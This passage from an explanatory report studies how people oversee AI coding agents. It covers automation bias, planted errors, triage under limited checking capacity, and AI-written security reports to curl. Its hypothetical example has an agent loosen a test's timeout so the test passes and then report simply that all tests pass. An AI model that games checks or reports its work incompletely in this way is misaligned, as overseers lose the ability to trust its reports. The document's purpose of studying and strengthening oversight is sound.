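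People also have to understand what a correct result means. In November 2026 a startup announced that it had used an Anthropic model to prove a conjecture about quantum computers, posed in 2009 by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The result implies that for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use vastly fewer looks at the input than an ordinary one. A professor then told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson (2026) replied in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the theorem only rules out a kind of speed-up that he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist, and that it has no effect on quantum factoring.

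Aaronson believed the proof of his own conjecture, though he had not yet understood it, because it came with a Lean certificate and other experts had gone through and understood it. He relied on experts in much the same way as Hardwig's layperson does, except that Lean now does part of the checking that used to depend on the experts' care.

Understanding a proof can take much longer than checking it. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009, could not read OpenAI's proof of it without AI help. She spent weeks studying it with colleagues before explaining it in public talks. The ETH refutation became easier to follow sooner, as Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These simpler proofs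 are more useful to an overseer than running the same Lean file again, because a person can follow the argument and see what it depends on.

### Rerunning the 412 tests

Claim 2, the agent's report that all 412 tests also pass on its new repair, needs the same two kinds of attention. The engineer reruns the tests on a clean copy that the agent can't change, and they pass. This confirms the claim as worded, but its value depends on how good the tests are.

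The engineer first asks who wrote the tests. Suppose the project's version history shows that the company's staff wrote 400 and the agent added 12 during its first repair. The agent's tests deserve less weight, because if the agent misunderstood what the software should do, it would probably build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests.

The history also shows that the agent edited three of the 400 tests. Two edits only update a name that the repair changed. The third raises the time allowed for confirming an order from two seconds to ten. When the engineer restores the old limit, the test fails, because the three servers now wait for one another and a confirmation takes four seconds. The company should decide whether four seconds is acceptable, but it could not have learned of the delay from the statement "all 412 tests pass".

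Mathematicians guard against the same thing. Rute (2025) describes a colleague who wanted a separate file for each open problem, so that anyone could quickly show that a submitted proof had changed the theorem or added an assumption. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a Lean tool called comparator takes a theorem stated in its own file and certifies that the submitted code proves exactly that theorem. The engineer can do something similar by keeping the approved tests where the agent can't edit them.

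Finally, an overseer should ask what the tests leave out. The company was losing orders while all 400 of its tests were passing, so the tests would pass whether or not the fault was still there. A passing result therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence for claim 1, that the agent fixed the fault. It is still good evidence that the agent hasn't broken the features the tests cover.

To test the repair itself, the engineer writes a new test that sends two orders to different servers at the same moment, and runs it on the *old* software first. If the old software passes, the test is no use. Suppose the old software loses an order in one of every 200 pairs. The chance that a test of *k* pairs misses the fault is:

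chance of missing it = (1 − 1/200)^k

If the fault were still as common as before, a test of 200 pairs would have about a 37 percent chance of showing no losses, and a test of 1,000 pairs about a 0.7 percent chance, so the engineer uses 1,000. The new repair loses nothing in that test, so the fault is very unlikely to be as common as before. But if the repair had only made the fault rarer, at one pair in 10,000, the test would still show no losses about 90 percent of the time.

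### Favouring what is easy to check

Overseers who learn to ask for evidence like this may start to neglect everything else. A report with 412 passing tests looks thorough, so an overseer may release the repair without asking about billing. The demand for such evidence can also affect how models behave, since a developer who rewards an agent for passing tests may be rewarding it for changing the tests.

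SCORE shows how this drift happens even to careful people. Its organisers drew papers at random, but researchers could attempt only the replications they had the skills, money and interest for. Psychology made up 24.6 percent of the eligible papers but 35.4 percent of the completed replications, while education's share fell from 11.5 to 7.9 percent.

Skipping the easy checks would not correct this drift, because rerunning the 412 tests takes the engineer only a few minutes and leaves almost as much time for claim 5. To keep the ease of a check from deciding which claims matter, the engineer can rank the claims by how much damage each would do if it were false, before thinking about how to check any of them. Claim 5 would then rank near the top, because an error could take down another team's software, and claim 3 would rank near the bottom.

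A claim that is hard to check can often be split into parts, some of them easy to check. For claim 5, the engineer can quickly test the programs that a search finds, but the search can miss others, such as billing. Tyner and colleagues published the share of each discipline at every stage, so their readers can see what the replications under-represent. The engineer can similarly use the release note to name the components that nobody examined.

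Some claims can't be checked at all. The engineer can't establish why the agent preferred this method to another, so the decision to release the repair shouldn't depend on the agent's explanation.

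## Keeping the human checker from deferring to the machine

Rerunning tests, reading logs and searching for affected components only help if the engineer does them attentively. Staying attentive gets harder as the agent's record improves, because someone who has read many accurate reports has little reason to expect a bad one. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or on the absence of an alert, even when other available evidence contradicts them.

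The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong advice. For example, an engineer might delete an old settings file because the agent reported that nothing uses it, even though a search shows that the billing component reads it. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the agent's report doesn't mention billing, the engineer may never think to check it.

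### From cockpits to clinics

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator that gave a false engine fire warning. The engine's other instruments showed nothing wrong, but every pilot who saw the warning shut the engine down. Most of them later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, although there had been none.

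A year later, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor a set of gauges and told them the gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without an aid. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

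In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such results mainly to attention. People with a reliable aid move their attention to other tasks, which is often sensible, and they may fail to take in contrary evidence even while looking straight at it. The two researchers found the problem in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions do not reliably prevent it.

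*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 percent when the suggestion was right to 19.8 percent when it was wrong, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

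In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 percent of cases, experts abandoned a correct assessment after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The figure is probably lower than in the mammogram study partly because it excludes cases where the expert would have been wrong anyway.

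### An average that hides lost corrections

AI help can make people worse at catching a model's errors without changing their overall accuracy much. Shi and colleagues found that a model's errors overlap less with human errors than with another model's. They also tested how AI help affects human judgement. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. Many of the items resemble an overseer's work, such as deciding whether a model is being deceptive or an agent's plan is unsafe. They took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer for each item.

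The raters worked either alone or with one of two kinds of help:

- **Candidate answers.** Claude Sonnet gave up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy was 62.5 percent without help, 61.7 percent with candidate answers and 64.5 percent with subtasks. But on items that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7 percent without help to 20.6 percent with candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 percent to 21.8 percent with subtasks.

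The published percentages give these approximate results for every 1,000 items:

| Items | Number | Humans right without help | Humans right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| **All, with candidate answers** | **1,000** | **625** | **617** |
| Gemini right | 634 | 493 | 565 |
| Gemini wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 |
| **All, with subtasks** | **1,000** | **625** | **645** |

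With candidate answers, the raters got 48 more answers right on items that Sonnet had also got right, and 56 fewer on items that it had got wrong. The two changes nearly cancel out in the average, but the losses matter more to an overseer. Someone who already has Sonnet's answers gains little from people who agree with the correct ones. The 56 lost answers would have corrected Sonnet's errors, which is the main reason to have people check the model.

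The results for unsafe plans show the danger. Raters working alone judged 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2 percent for those given candidate answers and 84.9 percent for those given subtasks. Raters with help were better at recognising safe plans but worse at recognising unsafe ones, so they seem to have become more willing to approve plans of both kinds.

Giving raters several answers to choose from did little to protect them. When Sonnet's preferred answer to a question about deception was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11 percent of the time, even though they couldn't see which one Sonnet preferred. The subtasks often left raters little to work out for themselves. On one set of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96 percent of the answers.

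Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't show that the help caused the changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that raters were assigned to conditions at random. The raters also saw suggestions from a separate run of the model, and these could differ from the answers used to sort the items into right and wrong. For two of the eight datasets, the model could search the web when producing those answers but not when helping the raters. This may explain why candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 percentage points on one set of factual questions.

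Still, the loss of corrections was similar for two models and two kinds of help, and the randomised mammogram-style experiments found an effect in the same direction.

### Failing to notice that the machine has got worse

A model that was reliable last month may be less reliable after an update, and the overseer needs to notice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this problem. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped classify heart sounds, and made it malfunction more and more. The physicians' accuracy fell along with the system's, even at stages when the physicians were more accurate than the system. Their confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI, so some may have blamed themselves for its faults.

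Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, summarises the trial's figures. The system's reliability fell from 90 percent to 60, then 50, and finally zero, while the physicians' accuracy dropped from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only six physicians (12.5 percent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

The system was always wrong at the last stage, so the physicians must have overruled it in more than half of the cases. But a physician can overrule many individual answers without concluding that the system is broken, and will then have no reason to report it or switch it off.

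The trial tested a single skill, and 38 percent of the physicians were still in training. In the last stage, the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues, which may have made the cases harder for other reasons. Real systems rarely fail so abruptly. A slower decline could be even harder to notice, but the trial didn't test that.

### Where a check breaks down

Overseers often check a system's work and still miss the fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the required tests missed. The researchers told participants that these tests covered only basic functions, so passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

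The study has usable results for 71 tasks with such a defect. This is how many of them got through each stage of checking:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The code contained a hidden defect | 71 |
| The participant did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| The checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| It produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
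| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28, or 39 percent.

Most of the losses came from irrelevant checks. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example would not necessarily have shown this, and neither would asking the agent to check its own code. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should be zero.

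The participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Skilled Python programmers fixed more defects than beginners, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less.

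After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had actually performed. The share of hidden defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. They did extra checking about as often as before, but it more often led them to recognise the defect. Practice may also have contributed, and the defects varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing one 8 percent of the time and another 75 percent.

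The engineer needs checks as specific as the refund test. For claim 5, that no other component is affected, the engineer could, for example, place an order and compare the resulting invoice with the order record.

People also catch fewer errors when disagreeing takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a 2025 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels for images. Those who had to correct any error they flagged were more likely to let wrong suggestions stand. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than people who liked it, but Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups may explain this. A company can at least make objecting easier, for example by letting the engineer send back a repair with a one-line reason instead of writing the correct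 code.

### Trusting too little

People can also reject a machine's advice when they should take it. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when they had also seen the algorithm do better. They called this *algorithm aversion*.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those who could use a language model and 74 percent for those who couldn't, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Some physicians may have dismissed correct advice from the model, though others may not have known how to use it well. According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel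 Emanuel and co-authors argued in JAMA that where AI alone is consistently better than people, adding a human to correct it will probably make the results worse.

Their argument applies only where the AI's advantage is large enough. In Shi and colleagues' data, Sonnet was right on 65.3 percent of items and unaided people on 62.5 percent. An overseer who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78 percent, but nobody has found a dependable way to choose. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets and methods, mostly based on how confident the human and the model were. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below those of the better source alone.

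Two experiments that changed only the label on a piece of advice suggest that people who distrust AI are still prone to automation bias. In Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), *Do as AI say*, physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that was written by human experts but sometimes labeled as coming from AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whichever label it had.

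In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some exercises and 2 for others. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the other half read that an AI system had.

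When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague. Their own marks ended up an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given the 5, and 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the AI label increased this distance by about 22 percent. A teacher who left the harsh mark alone would have been 3 points off, so both groups corrected about half of the error on average. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect either way.

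Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers' beliefs about the AI's ability. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both situations. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. The evidence that the label has an effect is much stronger than the evidence about why it does.

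An overseer's general attitude to AI is therefore a poor measure of how well they check it. A company would learn more from counting how many of the agent's false claims the engineer catches and how many of its true claims the engineer rejects. It needs both counts because an engineer who rejects every claim would score perfectly on the first.

### Answering before seeing the AI's view

One popular remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that an August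 2026 Nature Medicine study also suggests that committing first may help.

In the physician trial, Schlicker and colleagues had one group classify each heart sound before seeing the AI's answer, but that group's performance still fell. According to Neely, the group was right only 52 percent of the time in the last stage, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The groups were small, so the method may not have made things worse, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

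A first answer helps only if the person has good grounds for it and sticks to it when the machine offers nothing better. A physician who is unsure what a heart sound means may reasonably defer to a system that was right 90 percent of the time an hour ago. The engineer is in a better position because company code and documentation offer evidence the agent may not have used. Before reading the agent's report, the engineer could list the components that read order records. If billing is on that list but missing from the report, the engineer has something specific to check.

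Writing the list down also creates a record. If the engineer's first answers were often right and the final ones wrong, the company can tell that the agent's reports are doing harm.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations meant to help people spot bad advice can also make the advice more persuasive. DHInsights describes research in which physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions using an AI system's prediction, which came either alone or with a written explanation or example images. In some situations the explanations did more harm than good, and laypeople were easily swayed when the AI sounded confident.

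Explanations are better at keeping people from deferring to an AI system when they make its answers easier to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI system that sometimes suggested the wrong exit. In hard mazes, people relied less on wrong suggestions when the system highlighted its route, because they could follow the line and see whether it crossed a wall. The highlighting made little difference in easy mazes, where people could check the suggested exit without it.

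A paragraph from the agent about why the repair is safe is more like the written skin diagnosis than the highlighted route, because the engineer would have to redo much of the analysis to test it. The agent would help more by showing the exact search it ran for other programs that use the changed code, and its results. The engineer can repeat that search in seconds and see what it left out. Shi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

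### Planted errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. This is a problem for anyone checking an AI system, because its errors become rarer as it improves.

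Airports insert fake images of weapons into the pictures that security staff see. Overseers of AI can similarly plant known errors in the work that people review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes using planted errors both as a measurement and as a warning, so that a reviewer who misses several gets a break or more training. Neely also recommends measuring how often reviewers catch planted errors, and setting thresholds at which the machine must defer.

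There is a strong case for using planted errors to measure how many errors reviewers miss, because a company otherwise has no idea. It is less clear that planted errors keep reviewers alert. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the effect of a single obvious failure may wear off very quickly.

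The company should plant the errors in copies of real repairs, so that none can reach customers, and tell the engineer the results soon after. The errors also need to resemble the ones that matter, because an engineer who catches ten planted spelling mistakes may still miss a broken invoice.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers may use the results for other purposes. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might then learn to spot the planted errors instead of real ones.

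### Accountability for both kinds of mistake

Telling people they will be held accountable can help, depending on what they are accountable for. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this effect. In the 1998 study, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference, although pilots who felt more responsible made fewer omission errors.

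Accountability can also encourage deference. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who overrule an AI system may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to go along with the machine even when it seems wrong. The engineer will have the same reason to defer if managers demand an explanation whenever the engineer delays a sound repair but blame the agent whenever a bad one gets through. Managers should review a sample of both delays and approvals, including approvals that caused no trouble.

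### Fewer requests and more practice

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Mitchell and colleagues describe how repeated requests lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study without human participants, suggests that asking a person to approve every action can be less safe than asking about fewer actions.

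Mitchell and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what the agent may do alone, having software check whatever needs no judgement, and showing the reviewer related changes together. An engineer who sees a whole repair at once can notice that two harmless-looking changes are dangerous together, but might miss this when reviewing forty separate requests. Some actions can't be left for a review at the end, however. The agent should still have to stop and ask before it deletes customer records, for example.

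Mitchell and colleagues did not test these proposals. Their approach also depends on choosing the right requests to remove, because nobody will review the corresponding actions beforehand.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that, over the years, overseeing AI agents wears away the skills and attention that oversight needs. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem as an "irony of automation". When a machine does most of the work, people get less practice at it but still have to step in when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that this decline may affect the agents too. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, quick approvals from tired reviewers could train a model to write smooth summaries that discourage questions.

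A 2025 study of four Polish clinics offers some direct evidence of lost skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed *without* AI, before and after the clinics began using it for some patients. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain the drop, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the evidence for skill loss so far as limited.

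Even so, regular practice without AI seems a reasonable precaution. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that knowledge of the work helps people find defects, but experience with AI agents may not. The engineer could repair one fault a month without the agent, preferably in a part of the software that the agent usually handles.

### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in medicine, hiring and policing. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

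- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it

For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, recommends set procedures for overriding a system and warns against reflexively dismissing or blindly accepting its advice.

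These requirements are sensible, and the authority to stop a system is essential. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of them. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not reliably prevent the bias, and most physicians in the heart-sound trial failed to report that the system had got worse, even though they knew they were in an experiment.

Article 14 also doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A hospital could appoint a trained doctor with full authority to overrule its diagnostic system and still not know whether that doctor would notice a wrong diagnosis. To find out, it could plant some wrong diagnoses among old cases and count how many the doctor corrects.

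## Choosing what to check when claims outrun capacity

So far the engineer has had one repair to examine. If the company likes the agent, it will run many copies, which may soon produce more reports than its engineers can read. Even a reviewer who catches every planted error can't catch errors in a report that nobody reads. *Checking capacity* is the number of claims that people can properly check in a given time.

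### Fifty checks a day

Suppose the agents send in 1,000 repair reports a day, and 2 percent are defective, meaning that they contain a false claim that matters. The engineers have time to check 50 reports, and checking a defective report exposes the defect 80 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, like the others about the company. If the engineers choose the 50 reports at random, an average day looks like this:

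1. The agents send in 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 defective reports.
2. The 50 reports that the engineers check include 50 × 0.02 = 1 of them.
3. The engineers catch 1 × 0.80 = 0.8 defects.
4. The other 20 − 0.8 = 19.2 escape.

The *escape rate*, the share of defective claims that nobody catches, is therefore 96 percent. More careful checking would hardly help, because even engineers who caught every defect in the claims they checked would only lower it to 95 percent.

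| How the engineers choose 50 reports | Reports | Defective | Caught | Escaped | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1,000 | 20 | 0.8 | 19.2 | 96% |
| At random, after volume doubles | 2,000 | 40 | 0.8 | 39.2 | 98% |
| By triage that finds half the defective reports | 1,000 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 60% |

When the volume doubles, the engineers still catch 0.8 defects a day. They can't tell from their own work that twice as many are getting through, and neither can a manager who counts only the defects they catch.

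*Triage* means deciding which reports to check first. In the table, triage catches ten times as many defects as random checking, because ten of the 20 defective reports are among the 50 checked.

Checking the reports where a defect would do the most damage can help even if nobody can guess which reports are defective. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 reports concern code that handles customer orders, where a missed defect costs $10,000, and a missed defect anywhere else costs $100. If defects are equally common everywhere, checking those 50 reports catches an average of 0.8 defects a day, the same as 50 random checks. But it prevents $8,000 of damage a day, compared with about $476 for random checks.

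### What triage can't see

Triage by likelihood of error only works if defective reports look different from sound ones. A repair that edits the company's tests, or a log full of failed commands, is a good reason to look closer. But if the agent never opened the billing component and broke it as a result, its report may look just like one on a sound repair.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this problem for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. Before a state pays benefits, an experienced reviewer can double-check the caseworker's decision, but states don't have enough staff to check every detail of every case. To choose what to check, a state can use a statistical model to rank cases by risk of error, or have an AI system read each file and flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a pay stub. Flags are quicker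 to check, but the AI can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file points to it.

In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started with payment error rates of at least 6 percent. Checking AI flags alone brought 19 of them below that level, and risk ranking alone brought 25. Using both brought 26, usually at a much lower cost than risk ranking alone. In Massachusetts, reviewers who relied on flags ran out of them while the error rate was still too high. The combined method can still miss errors because reviewers don't search a flagged case any further, so they could correct a person's wages and miss an undisclosed job.

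These results depend on guesses about what AI can do. Chohlas-Wood assumed, for example, that it would flag 80 percent of the errors visible in a file. The flags-only result was 19 jurisdictions, but it ranged from 14 to 27 depending on which kinds of error the AI was assumed to detect.

States know about undisclosed jobs partly because they also audit at random. Each month, auditors re-interview recipients from a sample of households and collect new information. The company needs random audits too, because if it only checks what triage selects, it will never learn about the defects that triage misses.

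Suppose the engineers spend 40 checks on the riskiest reports, which contain nine of the 20 defective ones, and ten on a random sample of the rest. They catch about 7.3 defects a day instead of 8, and only one every 11 working days comes from the random checks. Now suppose an update adds 20 defective reports a day of a kind that triage can't detect. The engineers would find as many defects as before in the 40 triaged checks. In the random checks, they would find one every four working days, or about 11 in two months instead of the expected four.

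### How many clean checks are enough

Companies want to check less because checking limits how much time AI can save. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) illustrates this with figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of how well models do professional work. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished version. So if an expert reviews everything, even a model that worked instantly would make the work only 3.7 times faster (404 / 109).

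Anyone who wants to stop checking a kind of claim first needs evidence that errors are rare. By the same rule of thumb as for short track records, showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below *q* takes about 3/*q* random checks with no errors, or 150 for 2 percent. If the true rate were 2 percent, the chance of finding no errors in 150 checks would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5 percent.

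The company could do 150 checks in three days, but showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take 3,000 checks, or 60 working days. It also needs more checks because its engineers miss a fifth of the defects. They need about 188 checks that find no defects to show that the rate is below 2 percent.

A good model can easily fail this test. If only 1 percent of its reports were defective, even a perfect checker would have a 22 percent chance of getting 150 clean results. The overseer can continue after one error, but then needs about 240 checks in total with no second error.

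Like the source grade, the count starts again with each new model version. If the developer released a version every month, the company could finish the 2 percent test in three days and use the result for the rest of the month. It could not finish the 0.1 percent test before the next release, because its engineers can make only about 1,100 checks a month.

The right target depends on what a missed defect costs. Lijo calculates the error rate at which checking stops being worthwhile:

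break-even rate = average time to find a defect / (cost of a missed defect − cost of fixing one found in time)

If checking a claim for a defect takes an average of five minutes, fixing a defect takes ten, and dealing with one that escapes takes 600, the break-even error rate is 5 / 590, or about 0.85 percent. It would take 352 clean checks to show that a model's error rate is below that.

In Lijo's model of checking, a worker should stop looking when the chance that a defect remains has fallen to the break-even rate, however high it was at the start. Better AI models therefore make the work faster but don't reduce the number of errors that escape, until they are good enough that workers can skip checking altogether. Making defects easier to find does reduce that number.

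With these costs and a 2 percent error rate, the best plan is to spend about 4.3 minutes on every report. For 1,000 reports a day, that comes to 72 hours of checking, or nine full-time engineers. The calculation assumes that the chance of finding a defect depends only on how long someone looks, but for claim 5 it also depends on where they look. Still, a company could use the calculation to decide whether it has enough checkers.

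Trusting an AI model too much is also worse than trusting it too little. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can lose up to 33.5 minutes per task, counting the damage from missed defects, while one who thinks they are ten times more common than they are loses seven minutes.

### Whether audits deter

Random audits may also prevent defects if people who send in bad reports fear getting caught. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that potential offenders weigh what they would gain against the punishment they can expect. By this reasoning, an audit deters someone if:

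chance of getting caught × penalty > gain

Suppose human contractors wrote the 1,000 reports, and one of them could save $100 by claiming to have run tests that he had skipped. The engineers check 5 percent of reports and notice 80 percent of the defects in those, so he has a 4 percent chance of getting caught, and the penalty must exceed $2,500 to deter him. If the number of reports doubled and the engineers checked no more than before, the chance would fall to 2 percent and the penalty would have to exceed $5,000.

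The United States is about to use audits in a similar way. From October 2027, states with SNAP error rates of 6 percent or more will pay part of the benefits, starting at 5 percent of the total. The penalty depends on a state's overall error rate, estimated from the random sample, so a state gains little from having most of its cases go unaudited. But the threat can also change behaviour in unwanted ways. According to Chohlas-Wood, some states have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the programme.

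This reasoning may not apply to a language model. The contractor knows about the audits, remembers the last fine and wants to keep his money. The model has no money to lose, and the session that produced a false report has usually ended by the time anyone checks it. Audits change what later sessions do only if someone acts on the results, for example by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions. Retraining could also backfire if it taught the model to make errors that the audits miss.

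A penalty in the prompt may still influence a model. In an experiment by Lijo, the instructions gave an AI reviewer the costs of checking and of missing an error. The reviewer mostly checked only when the stated error rate was high enough to make checking worthwhile. But this shows only that the reviewer used the numbers it was given, and a plain instruction to check everything might have worked just as well. The company has a better chance of deterring the agent's developer, which does have money to lose, by tying the developer's fee to the audited error rate.

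### When good-looking reports become cheap

A long, careful report used to be some evidence that its author had done the work, because few people would spend hours writing up a guess. Suppose 90 percent of sound reports were once well written and detailed, compared with 20 percent of unsound ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5. Now that anyone can get such a report from a chatbot in a minute, both figures are close to 100 percent and the ratio is close to 1, so the extra length takes up the reader's time and provides almost no evidence that the report is sound.

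The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations, have seen this happen. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025), written by curl's lead developer, describes how they handled reports of security flaws. At the time, the project received three or four reports a week, and its seven-person security team took from a few hours to several days to assess each one.

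Many of the early AI-written reports were false. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), describe one that named a nonexistent function and detailed a crash that never happened. The share of reports the curl team could confirm fell from more than 15 percent to less than 5 percent, according to the Russian site Linux.org.ru (2026). In February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

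Later reports were mostly accurate, which made them harder to deal with. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. The project received hundreds of reports within a few months, all written with some help from AI, and most were correct but far too long. The team can't ignore them because some describe real vulnerabilities.

About ten new reports a day arrived for several days in October, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. That is roughly 20 times the rate of a year earlier. If each report took only four hours of someone's time, ten a day would keep five people busy full time.

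In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which Stenberg (2026) sorts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| The team's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| A real vulnerability | 5 |
| An ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner was right that something needed fixing in 41 of the 45 reports (91 percent), but right that it was a security problem in only 11 percent. Following the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The scanner therefore needs separate source grades for finding bugs and judging how serious they are. Many reports included code that reproduced the problem, which is more useful than good prose because the team can run it.

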